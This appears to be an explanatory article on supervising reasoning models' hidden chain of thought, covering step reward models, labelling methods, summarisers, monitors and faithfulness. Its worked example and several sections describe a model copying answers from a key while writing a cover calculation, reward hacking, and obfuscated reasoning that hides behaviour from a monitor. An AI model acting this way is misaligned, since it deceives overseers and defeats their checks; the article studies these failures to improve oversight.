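# Process supervision of chain-of-thought reasoning that users do not see in full

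## What is supervised, who sees it, and what consistent and faithful reasoning mean

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes to work through a task before it answers. Reasoning models are language models explicitly trained to write long chains of thought, sometimes thousands of words. The raw reasoning is this text exactly as the model produced it. Some providers (the companies that run the models) show users only a reasoning summary, which a second model often writes. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI releases summaries of its models' reasoning but not the raw text. Process supervision means judging the steps of the reasoning as well as the final answer, and a provider can apply it to reasoning that its users never read in full.

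Nearly all leading models use the transformer architecture, in which information passes from earlier layers to later ones and can return to the earlier layers only through text the model has already written. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, infer that a sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to go through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. On hard tasks, the model therefore does some of its reasoning in the chain of thought, though not necessarily all of it. How much a model can do without writing anything also varies by model. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, completes a greatly expanded set of tasks with no chain of thought.

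### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

Developers teach models to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the procedure to a loop: sample several answers to each of many questions, adjust the model so that the correct answers become more likely, and go round again with the same questions. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a precise version. For each question the model writes a group of $G$ outputs, each containing a chain of thought and an answer. Output $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm computes its advantage, meaning how far it beat the rest of the group:

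$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes outputs more likely when their advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. This applies to the whole output, so a reward for a good answer also reinforces whatever reasoning came before it.

Under outcome supervision, the reward depends only on the final answer. DeepSeek used it to train R1-Zero, the first version of its R1 model. A rule compared the model's answers to maths problems with known solutions, and tests checked its code. A second reward checked that the reasoning was between the right tags, but neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning, because DeepSeek suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. Where no simple rule can mark an answer, developers can use an outcome reward model, which is trained on whole solutions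 marked right or wrong and estimates whether a new solution reaches the correct answer. Developers can also use outcome supervision without further training, by sampling many solutions and keeping the one with the best score. Output verification similarly checks the delivered answer, code or proof, but not the private reasoning behind it.

Process supervision gives feedback on the intermediate steps of reasoning, usually through a process reward model that scores each step. Lambert describes a common scheme in which a correct step gets +1, a neutral one 0 and an incorrect one −1. The score measures step correctness, meaning whether the written step is true or valid, and a correct step may still not help solve the problem. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) argues that process supervision directly rewards the model for reasoning that people endorse,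 whereas outcome supervision may reward a bad process that reaches a good outcome. DeepSeek had a practical objection to learned reward models, whether they score processes or outcomes. In large-scale training, models find ways to score well without doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking, and retraining the reward model to keep up takes substantial resources.

Korbak and colleagues use "process supervision" in a wider sense, to mean any direct shaping of the reasoning, including rewards for being shorter, keeping to a certain style or leaving out offensive content. DeepSeek later added a reward for the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language. This counts as process supervision in the wider sense, even though the reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is true. In partial process supervision, a developer supervises only part of the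 reasoning, such as selected steps, claims that a program can extract and check, or a summary.

### Three readers

Who reads the chain of thought is a separate matter from how it is scored. The chain of thought has three possible readers. The program that computes the training reward may take it as input. The provider may run an automated monitor that checks it for signs of misbehaviour, so that the company can block or review a suspicious response. The provider may also show it to the user.

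The provider can grant or deny each of these readers access separately. It can reward reasoning steps that users never see, show users reasoning that it never rewarded or penalized, or let only its monitor read the reasoning.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the o1 models, reports that OpenAI decided not to train compliance with its policies or users' preferences onto the chain of thought. The company wanted to keep the option of monitoring the reasoning, and monitoring would reveal little if the model were not free to express its thoughts unaltered. It showed users a model-written summary instead, a decision for which it also gave commercial reasons. Rewards within one training run can differ in whether they cover the reasoning. DeepSeek based its helpfulness reward on the final reply alone, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, but based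 its harmlessness reward on the reasoning as well. DeepSeek also released the model publicly, so anyone who runs it can read the raw reasoning.

Outside evaluators are a possible fourth reader. Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified third parties the raw reasoning, because outsiders cannot otherwise reproduce the developers' measurements.

A reader who is denied access to the reasoning can still influence it. The same model weights usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding or penalising the output alone may change how the model reasons, an effect called feedback spillover. Korbak and colleagues also describe a less direct route, in which the people who rate a model's answers can see its reasoning, and their reactions to it may shape a reward model that is never given the reasoning. They also worry that showing the reasoning to the public would put developers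 under pressure to train it to look safe. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) suggests avoiding this pressure by leaving the raw reasoning alone and having a separate model summarise or clean it up for users.

A summary is different evidence from the raw reasoning, so checking the summary does not check the reasoning itself. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, warn that summarising may remove hedges, changes of direction and self-corrections, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

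### Four traces for one sum

Suppose a model is asked what a buyer pays for five £8 tickets with £10 off the total. The right answer is £30. Each of the four traces below consists of a chain of thought and an answer.

Trace 1 is sound. The model writes 5 × 8 = 40, then 40 − 10 = 30, and answers £30.

In trace 2 the model writes 5 × 8 = 45, then 45 − 15 = 30, and also answers £30. The multiplication and the discount are both wrong, and the two errors cancel. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) calls this kind of false positive "numerical coincidence". The subtraction is correct as arithmetic, but a strict marker would reject it even if the discount had been right, because it starts from the wrong product. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a collection of step-by-step judgements on hard mathematics, marks any step that depends on a wrong step as wrong.

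Trace 3 has the same steps as trace 1 and concludes that the price is £30. Then the model answers £32.

Trace 4 has the same text as trace 1, but the model took its answer, £30, from an answer key that someone had left in its working folder. It wrote out the calculation afterwards, and the calculation played no part in its choice of answer.

Three simple checks are available. An answer check compares the final answer with £30. A step check asks whether each line of the chain of thought is correct. A consistency check asks whether the final answer is the one that the reasoning arrives at, and this property is answer consistency. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, write it as a score of 1 or 0:

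$$\delta_{\text{consistency}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{ANS}(\text{final response}) = \text{ANS}(\text{draft})]$$

Here ANS extracts the conclusion that a piece of text explicitly states, whether or not that conclusion is true, and the draft is the chain of thought. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) uses another language model as the judge and instructs it to ignore whether the answer is correct. The judge is also told to allow the model to change its conclusion while reasoning, as long as its last conclusion matches its answer.

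| Trace | Answer check | Step check | Consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sound | passes | passes | passes |
| 2. Wrong steps, right answer | passes | **fails** | passes |
| 3. Concludes £30, answers £32 | **fails** | passes | **fails** |
| 4. Answer copied from the key | passes | passes | passes |

The answer check catches trace 3 only because £32 is wrong. Had the reasoning concluded £32 and the model then answered £30, the trace would have passed the answer check but still failed the consistency check. Xiong and colleagues point out that such a mismatch can improve accuracy, when a model reaches a wrong conclusion in its reasoning but then gives the right answer. It is still a problem for anyone who uses the reasoning to predict what the model will do.

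The advantage formula turns the first column into a training signal. Suppose the four traces form one group, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so traces 1, 2 and 4 each get an advantage of about +0.58 and trace 3 gets −1.73. The training step therefore pushes the model towards the cancelling errors in trace 2 and the copied answer in trace 4 as strongly as towards the sound calculation in trace 1. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) identifies these false positives as the main weakness of checking final answers. A reward for correct steps would remove trace 2 from the favoured group but not trace 4.

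The three checks cannot distinguish trace 4 from trace 1, however they are refined, because they use only the question, the reasoning and the answer, which are the same in both traces. Trace 4 lacks faithfulness, meaning that its written reasoning does not reflect what led the model to its answer. The AI company Anthropic compares the situation to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam and then seeing whether the student's written working mentions the note. Li and colleagues treat faithfulness as a relation between the text and the computation inside the model. Their definition requires that the model's internal activations encode the content of the step and that this encoding help to cause the output. Trace 4 may well meet the first condition, since the model presumably represents 5 × 8 = 40 in some form while writing it down, but it fails the second because that encoding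 did not help to cause the answer.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that nobody can yet read a model's internal computation well enough to measure faithfulness directly. Researchers therefore test it indirectly, often by changing the question. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) has a second model read the first model's reasoning on one question and predict its answer to a similar one. The measure is how much the reasoning improves the prediction. Changing the question can expose unfaithfulness that is visible only when the two runs are compared. If five tickets become six and the old key stays in the folder, anyone who has read trace 4 will predict £38, but a model that copies from the key will answer £30.

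### Monitorability

A provider that runs a monitor needs to catch particular behaviours, such as copying from an answer key, and may not need a full account of what went on inside the model. Monitorability is how well a reader of the reasoning can predict or detect properties of the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues give a testable definition, in which a behaviour is monitorable for a given class of monitors if such a monitor detects it more accurately than a baseline does on held-out cases. The same text can therefore be monitorable for a strong reader but not for a weak one, even though its faithfulness is the same for both.

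Reasoning can have either of the two properties without the other. Suppose the model writes that it took the total from a file named K7, and it did. The reasoning is faithful, but a monitor that cannot tell K7 is the answer key will not flag it. Now suppose the model remarks in passing that the folder contains the answers, then presents the multiplication as its reason for answering £30. That explanation is false, but the remark about the folder may be enough for a monitor to flag the response.

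Writers disagree about how closely the two properties are linked. Davies and Bearman say monitoring depends on five conditions: the reasoning must exist and be necessary for complex tasks, it must be readable, it must be faithful, the monitor must catch the harm, and reading the reasoning must add something to watching the model's actions. On that view, monitoring fails if the reasoning is unfaithful. Li and colleagues say that evidence for one property does not by itself establish the other. The ticket example supports Li and colleagues on the general point, since an account can be false overall and still reveal the culprit. But Davies and Bearman are right about trace 4 in its original form, because a monitor that reads only the text cannot find a sign of the key if the text contains none.

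Ordinary training also doesn't give a model any particular reason to leave such signs in. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch between training, which shapes the chain of thought to help produce a high-reward output, and monitoring, which reuses the text for a purpose that the training never served. The paper lists three processes that can weaken the connection between what a model writes and what it does: training for shorter reasoning, training against a monitor, and unintended generalisation from synthetic training documents. If training against a monitor penalises a model for mentioning the answer key, the model may learn to stop copying from the key, or it may learn to stop mentioning it. The second result is obfuscated reasoning, text that no longer mentions a behaviour the model still carries out.

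One question is whether process supervision makes reasoning correct, consistent or faithful when users do not see all of it. Achieving one of these properties does not guarantee the others. Another question is what users, monitors and developers gain and lose when a provider shows more of the reasoning.

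## How a system can check reasoning steps that users do not see

A provider that hides the raw reasoning from users still has the text and can check it at several points between training and the delivered answer. The timing determines what a check can achieve. A training reward makes some kinds of bad reasoning rarer in future, but stopping a bad reply now takes a check such as a monitor, which doesn't change the model.

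### From the training reward to the stored log

The table lists the checks in the order a full system would run them. A provider can leave out any check and may run the step scorer and the monitor on the same text.

| Stage | What it reads | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Answers to practice questions, sometimes with the reasoning | No individual reply | Anything it does not score, and behaviour that appears only after release |
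| Generation of the raw reasoning | The user's request, plus any files and tool results | Only reasoning that runs past a length limit | Errors in the text, and any computation the model does not write down |
| Step scorer | The question and the reasoning so far | A line of reasoning that scores badly | Convincing errors, and correct steps that played no part in the answer |
| Monitor | The raw reasoning, sometimes with a record of the model's actions | A reply that shows signs of misbehaviour | Misbehaviour that leaves no sign in what it reads |
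| Selection among candidates | The score of each candidate | Every candidate except the winner | Faults that all the candidates share |
| Writing of the answer and summary | The raw reasoning of the winning candidate | Raw wording that the provider does not want to show | Differences between the summary and the reasoning |
| Output check | The finished answer, code or proof | A wrong or harmful answer | Bad reasoning behind a good answer |
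| Stored log | Whatever the provider keeps from the earlier stages | Nothing, because the reply has already gone out | Anything the provider did not store |

The step scorer and the monitor look for different faults. If a model writes "the key in the folder gives £30", a step scorer may pass the line because it is true, but a monitor should flag it. If the model writes 5 × 8 = 45, the step scorer should mark it as wrong, but the monitor need not flag it. A system can also use the step scorer on unfinished solutions and continue only the promising ones, although this takes more computation (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*).

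An output check can be very good at verifying correctness. A program that verifies proofs, for instance, needs only the proof. But output checks are much weaker at detecting how the model reached its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) measured how often models acknowledge a hint that researchers placed in the question. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, acknowledged the hint in 93% of its reasoning traces and in none of its answers, so a provider that checked only the answers would have found no mention of it.

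The log can contain evidence that the text lacks. In the ticket example, trace 4 passes every check of the text even though its answer was copied. But if the model needed a tool to open the answer key, and the provider records tool use, an auditor can see that the model opened the file before answering. This justifies suspicion but doesn't prove copying, since a model might open the file and still work out the sum. A monitor that receives the tool record while the model is working could flag the trace in time to hold the answer back.

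### Where step labels come from

A step scorer is usually a process reward model, which learns from labelled steps. Before labelling, developers must decide what counts as a step. OpenAI simplified this in *Let's Verify Step by Step* by first training its model to put each step on a new line. Other developers divide the text at blank lines, at the ends of sentences or at words such as "wait" and "therefore". *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides the text by a budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The choice affects the labels, because a long step can contain one error among several true statements.

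The most direct way to label steps is to pay people to do it. PRM800K, the dataset from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 maths problems. OpenAI told labellers to mark a step positive if it was correct, reasonable, easy to verify and made progress towards the solution, neutral if it met all of these conditions except progress, and negative otherwise. The labellers knew the right final answer, but OpenAI did not give them a worked solution, to avoid biasing them towards one route.

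For most of the dataset, the labellers stopped at the first negative step. This kept the cost down, since they only had to find each solution's first mistake. OpenAI mostly showed them solutions that its current scorer rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, because the scorer must have misjudged at least one step in each. Labellers qualified by agreeing with the researchers on at least 75% of a set of test questions. The finished scorer still made mistakes. In a problem about two people swapping coloured balls, it passed a step that counted five favourable outcomes where there were ten.

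Sampling continuations removes the human labeller. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. They cut a solution off after step $i$, have a model finish it $N$ times, and compare each resulting answer $a_j$ with the known answer $a^*$. The label can be soft or hard:

$$y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*] \qquad\qquad y_i^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

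The soft label is the share of continuations that end correctly, and the hard label is 1 if at least one of them does. In the ticket example, most continuations from the false step 5 × 8 = 45 will subtract £10 and reach £35, but one in eight might correct the error and reach £30. The soft label is then 0.125, while the hard label is 1, the same as for a correct step.

More sampling makes this problem worse for hard labels. If a model has a 10% chance of recovering from a false step, the chance that at least one of four continuations recovers is $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%. With eight continuations, it is 57%. Shao and colleagues saw this effect when they compared their labels with 160 steps they had marked by hand. Hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more.

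Zhang and colleagues of Alibaba's Qwen team object that the success rate predicts whether the model will finish correctly, not whether the step is correct. The rate depends on the model's ability, since a strong model can recover from a wrong step and a weak one can fail after a correct step. They compared scorers trained on different labels using ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution. The test score combines accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions. The scorer trained on 264,000 human-labeled examples scored 56.5. With 860,000 examples, labels from a language model acting as judge gave 46.5, and labels from continuations gave 40.1 on the same examples.

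Their remedy was to keep an example only when the continuations and the judge agreed on where the error was. This left about 40% of the data, and the resulting scorer found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. They also tried requiring more than one continuation to succeed before a step counted as correct, but every stricter threshold made the scorer worse. One possible reason is that on a hard problem, most continuations from a correct step may fail, so a strict threshold can reject good steps even though it guards against lucky recoveries.

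The other difficulty is the amount of computation required, which *SCAN* (2025) names alongside noise as one of the method's two main problems. At eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution needs up to 80 continuations. A raw chain of thought with 500 steps would need up to 4,000, many of them long. Some developers use the method during training despite the computation it requires. *ProcessThinker* (2026), which trains models to reason about video, samples continuations from each partial solution and uses their average success rate as a reward.

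Rules can replace sampling wherever a program can look up the truth. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, train models to choose chess moves and to explain them in a fixed format. The model first learns the format from 10,000 artificial examples. Each one goes through three candidate moves and states, for instance, which piece a move captures and how likely it is to win. A simple program can then extract each claim from its expected place and compare it with the rules of chess or with the output of Stockfish, a strong chess engine. The reward is

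$$R = R_{\text{form}} + R_{\text{acc}} + \lambda \sum_{k} w_k r_k$$

where $R_{\text{form}}$ rewards the right format, $R_{\text{acc}}$ rewards the right move, $r_k$ is the score for claims of type $k$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the reasoning counts. The weights $w_k$ add up to 1 and shift during training towards the claims that the model still gets wrong. Suppose it scores 0.9 on captures and 0.4 on win rates. With one plausible setting of the formula (a temperature of 0.5), captures get a weight of 0.27 and win rates get 0.73.

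Claims about history or geography can't be checked the way a chess engine checks moves. *FARCA* (2026) describes earlier systems that break the reasoning into single facts, check each one and combine the results. Because such checks take a lot of computation, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, use a method that takes much less. They score each sentence by how its terms occur together in a large body of text. Their complete training runs took between a fifth and a tenth of the time of four other methods. However, terms that often appear together may not be related in the way the sentence claims. Marie Curie's name appears near both Warsaw, where she was born, and Paris, so a sentence that wrongly gives Paris as her birthplace could still score well.

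A fourth approach is to plant errors, so that their positions are certain. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start with a chain of logical steps verified by a symbolic prover (a program that applies formal rules of inference). They corrupt one step and use the prover to confirm that the false conclusion does not follow from the earlier steps. They then recompute every later step as if the false conclusion were true, and translate both chains into ordinary language. In the ticket sum, this would mean changing 40 to 45 and then writing 45 − 10 = 35.

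For some errors, such as applying a rule backwards, the conclusion may happen to be true, so the program checks the direction of the rule instead. Chi and Wang also used 100 of their examples to test existing models. Gemini 3.1 scored 94% at judging steps valid or invalid but found the first bad step in only 83% of the chains. GPT-5 scored 87% and 58% on the same tasks. The method makes it certain where the error lies, but it covers a narrow range of errors because the planted mistakes come from fixed templates, and it suits problems with an explicit logical form.

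All of these methods work best on tidy solutions, and hidden reasoning is often untidy. A model may try an idea that fails and then go back. A labeller who stops at the first mistake would mark the trace as failing there, even if the model corrects the mistake in its next sentence. In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a leading step scorer on reasoning from two different models and found that the scores overlapped heavily. The scorer separated the two models better when given their final responses. They also used four scorers to select 1,000 traces each for training a smaller model. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, training on the traces selected by two of the scorers improved the model less than training on a random selection.

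Zou and colleagues built a scorer for raw reasoning that combines a judge's view of each step's quality, the step's fit with the previous step, and its similarity to a step in the final response. The similarity measure penalises digressions, but it also gives higher scores to reasoning that resembles the final response. It would rate trace 4 highly because the copied answer and the calculation agree.

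### Turning step scores into one score

To choose between whole solutions, a system has to combine each solution's step scores. Suppose candidate A has three steps with scores of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.97, and candidate B reaches the same answer with scores of 0.99, 0.30 and 0.96.

| Way of combining the steps | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.30 |
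| Mean | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Last step only | 0.97 | 0.96 |

An answer check passes both candidates or fails both. Every rule in the table ranks A higher, but the last-step rule does so only barely. Which rule is right depends on how the scorer was trained. If each score is the probability that the step is correct, the product estimates the probability that the whole solution is correct, and the 0.30 should count heavily against B. If the scorer learned from continuations, each score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that point. B's scores then mean that this chance fell at the second step and recovered at the third. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using the last score for scorers of this kind, and found that it selected better answers than the product or the minimum. They add that a scorer used this way no longer serves the purpose of a process reward model.

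The product also penalises length. A chain of 100 steps that each score 0.99 gets a product of 0.37, far below candidate A. *Let's Verify Step by Step* reports a slight bias of this kind but little difference in practice, with the product leading to a correct answer on 78.2% of test problems and the minimum on 77.6%. Those solutions were short, and the bias would be larger on a chain of thought with hundreds of steps. The mean can hide a fatal error in a long chain, because one low score among 100 high ones hardly changes it.

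In best-of-N selection, the model writes $N$ candidates and the system returns the one with the highest combined score. When two candidates give the same answer, as A and B do, choosing A changes only the summary or explanation that goes with it, since the user sees neither set of steps. Step scores affect the answer itself when candidates disagree.

Shao and colleagues also tried a form of voting, in which the system adds up the scores of all the candidates that give the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total:

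$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]\, S_i$$

Here $S_i$ is the combined score of candidate $i$. Suppose three more candidates share a different answer and have a product score of 0.35 each, for a total of 1.05. They would outvote A alone (0.90) but not A and B together (1.19). So B decides the result, even though a step check would have rejected its doubtful reasoning.

A scorer may also fail to give B's second step the low score it deserves. Zhang and colleagues tested scorers on solutions with correct answers and at least one wrong step, and every outside scorer caught fewer than half of them. Their own two scorers, which differ in size, caught 54% and 58%. Four of the outside scorers gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of responses, so they were mostly checking answers rather than steps.

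Generating more candidates gives the system more chances to find a good solution, but also more chances to find a bad one that the scorer wrongly rates highly. When Shao and colleagues used small reward models, accuracy fell as they added candidates, but it kept rising with their largest reward model.

### How a summariser works and how to check it

After selection, the system writes the answer and often a summary of its reasoning. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), the summaries that leading providers display are far shorter than the hidden reasoning and can misrepresent it.

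Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, describe in detail a summariser that shortens long text for the reasoning model instead of for users. The reasoning model writes until its current stretch reaches about 4,000 tokens. A second model then reads the question and all but the last 128 tokens of that stretch, and writes a summary of at most 512 tokens. The reasoning model continues from the summary and those last 128 tokens. The system can keep all the old summaries or have the summariser merge the previous one into the next.

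To train the summariser, Cao and Xie use a reward that requires no correct answers. They first let the reasoning model continue from its full reasoning and store what it writes. Then they measure how much less likely each stored token $y_i$ becomes when the model has only the shortened version:

$$\Delta_i = \log \pi(y_i \mid \text{question, shortened text}, y_{<i}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid \text{question, full reasoning}, y_{<i})$$

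Here $\pi$ is the reasoning model's probability for the token. If a token has a probability of 0.8 after the full reasoning and 0.4 after the shortened text, $\Delta_i$ is about −0.69. The reward averages these losses, so a summary scores well if the model continues from it as it would have from the full reasoning. A plain average favoured summaries that copied the latest lines, so the reward gives more weight to tokens that those lines alone predict poorly.

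This criterion keeps the information that the model needs for its next steps, which may not be what an overseer needs. A remark that the folder contains the answers might not affect the next line of arithmetic, so a summariser trained this way could drop it without penalty. Summaries for users can also omit things to save space, to be easier to read, or because the provider wants to hide its methods.

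A summary can leave out things the model wrote or add things it didn't. In trace 2 of the ticket example, the model writes 5 × 8 = 45 and then subtracts 15. One summary might read, "Multiplied the price by five and took off the discount," which leaves out both errors and would fit trace 1 equally well. Another might read, "5 × 8 = 40, and 40 − 10 = 30," which is correct arithmetic but misreports what the model wrote. A step check on the summary alone would pass the second summary, so the provider has to compare the summary with the trace.

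Cao and Xie do this with fixed programs that extract items from the reasoning and its summary. They measure the share of items in the reasoning that the summary keeps, and the share of items in the summary that are absent from the reasoning or conflict with it. On maths problems, with the larger of their two reasoning models, training the summariser cut the share of absent or conflicting items from 30% to 7%, but raised the share of items kept only from 22% to 27%.

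They also compare what the model writes after the summary with what it writes after the full text. This comparison can reveal that the summary lost something no extractor was designed to find, if the loss affects the next stretch of reasoning. For a more direct check on misbehaviour, a provider could run the same monitor on the summary and on the raw reasoning, and count the cases it flags only in the raw reasoning. All of these checks require the raw text, so users cannot run them.

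### Supervising only part of the system

Checking every step of a long private chain of thought is expensive, and rewarding every step may change how the model writes. Developers can limit the supervision in several ways.

| Design | Cost | Assumption on which it rests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward chosen claims in the reasoning | A way to extract the claims and a source of truth for each kind | The claims that a program can check are the ones that matter |
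| Reward a summary of the reasoning | Extra text for every sample and a judge to check it | The summary matches the reasoning |
| Reward only the output | Usually the lowest, with one check per answer | Good answers mostly come from acceptable reasoning |
| Use separate models for the reasoning and the answer | A second model to train and run | The answer follows the reasoning, and penalties on the answer do not reach the reasoning model |
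| Use step scores only to select | Several full candidates for every question, and a scorer | At least one candidate is sound, and the scorer can recognise it |

A model rewarded for claims it chooses to make can learn to choose whichever claims raise the reward. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that when the reward was based on the number of supported claims in a response, a true but irrelevant claim counted as much as a relevant one, so a model can raise its score with filler. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the full reward only if every claim has support. Filler then puts the reward at risk without increasing it, but the safest response is to claim very little, so they also penalize answers with little information. Checking claims by rule, as Kim and colleagues do, takes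 little computation once the system exists, but the model must reason in a format that the checker can parse, which strongly constrains reasoning that a provider may want to leave alone.

Wang and colleagues compare three targets for their reward: every claim in the chain of thought, the final answer alone, and a summary that the model writes after it has finished reasoning. Rewarding every claim took a lot of compute, and they suspect that the judge misread tentative or later-corrected steps as errors. The summary avoids this problem because it should contain only what the model settled on. But the judge checks whether the summary's claims are true, not whether the summary reports the reasoning accurately, so a model could reason badly and still earn the reward by writing a summary whose claims are true. Adding the comparison from the ticket example would prevent this, but the judge would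 have to read the raw reasoning again.

Rewarding only the output avoids direct pressure on the raw reasoning, but it also rewards correct guesses and risks feedback spillover. Using separate models is meant to prevent the spillover. One model reasons, and a second reads the reasoning and writes the answer. The developer can reward both for correct answers but apply penalties for wording or tone only to the second. A penalty for mentioning the answer key would then change what the second model writes without training the first to hide the key. Cao and Xie separate the two completely, since they train only the summariser and keep the reasoning model's weights fixed. However, using two models makes it harder to guarantee that the answer is consistent with the reasoning. The second model can ignore or misread the reasoning, so a monitor might approve a chain of thought that had little to do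 with the answer.

Using step scores only for selection puts no training pressure on the reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* took this approach. OpenAI trained the scorer on the labels but never used it to train the model that wrote the solutions. Selection adds computation to every question, since eight candidates take roughly eight times as much as one, and OpenAI's largest comparison used 1,860 candidates per problem. The model also never improves, so it keeps producing candidates like B, and the scorer has to reject them. If the developer later fine-tunes a model on the selected solutions, the step scores become a training signal after all.

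## Experiments that reward correct steps: effects on accuracy and consistency

### Early comparisons on school and competition maths

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), released by DeepMind in November 2022, was the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision. The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of about 8,800 grade-school maths word problems. They measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems that the model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose written solution contains a wrong step. In the ticket example, trace 2 would count as a trace error because its mistakes cancel and leave a correct answer. Trace 4 would not count, even though the model copied the answer, because its arithmetic is correct.

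The outcome-supervised model was trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer, while the process-supervised model was trained to imitate solutions written by people. Each model then wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose one. For each system, two raters marked the steps in its solutions to 200 problems it had answered correctly.

| Training | Method of choosing | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
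|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Human-written steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Right answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Human-written steps | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Human-written steps | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |

The low end of each range includes only errors that both raters saw, and the high end includes errors that either rater saw. The type of training affected the answers little and apparently affected the steps much more, although the ranges are wide and overlap.

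The outcome reward model reduced trace error almost as much as the process reward model did, which is surprising because it was trained only on whether final answers were correct. Uesato and colleagues found that its scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with final-answer labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. Replacing the plain answer check with this reward model during training also cut the answer-trained model's trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%. Reducing trace error therefore did not require human step labels, at least in maths, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer.

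OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* followed in May 2023 and used harder problems and far more step labels. It compared reward models only by how well they chose among solutions. One test used 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 candidate solutions for each. The process reward model chose a correct answer for 72.9% of the questions, the outcome reward model for 63.8%, and a majority vote for 61.3%.

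Those two reward models were trained on different solutions, so OpenAI also ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. It used its large process reward model in place of human labellers to mark the same solutions either step by step or as a whole. The step labels produced a better reward model at every amount of data. OpenAI thinks DeepMind's 2022 study found little difference in final answers because it had few step labels. DeepMind trained its process reward model on 1,560 labelled solutions, compared with about 75,000 for OpenAI's.

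OpenAI graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers, so the experiment shows that step scores help to find right answers, but not how many of the chosen solutions had correct steps. OpenAI claimed that process supervision has the advantage of directly rewarding reasoning people endorse. The method could do this in training, but OpenAI did not reward the solution-writing model for its steps in this experiment. Neither study measured faithfulness, and Uesato and colleagues warn that the written steps need not represent the model's internal reasoning.

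### Rewarding claims that a program can check

Verifiable process supervision, the claim-checking method that Kim and colleagues published in May 2026, rewards the model that writes the reasoning. Its reward adds λ times the weighted claim scores to the scores for format and accuracy. They set λ to 1, so a perfect set of claims adds as much reward as a perfect move.

In chess, the program scores seven things: the win rate, the advantage measured in pawns, the likely continuation, captures, checks, forced mates, and whether the model chose the move it gave the highest win rate. Some claims can earn partial credit. A stated win rate earns full credit if it is within 0.1 percentage points of the chess engine's figure and none if it is more than 10 points away, so a model that writes 80% when the engine gives 85% gets about half credit. For the continuation, the first move must match, and matching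 earlier moves counts more than matching later ones.

The weights depend on how well the model is doing. If $\mu_k$ is a running average of its score on claims of type $k$, then

$$w_k \propto \exp\left(\frac{1-\mu_k}{T}\right)$$

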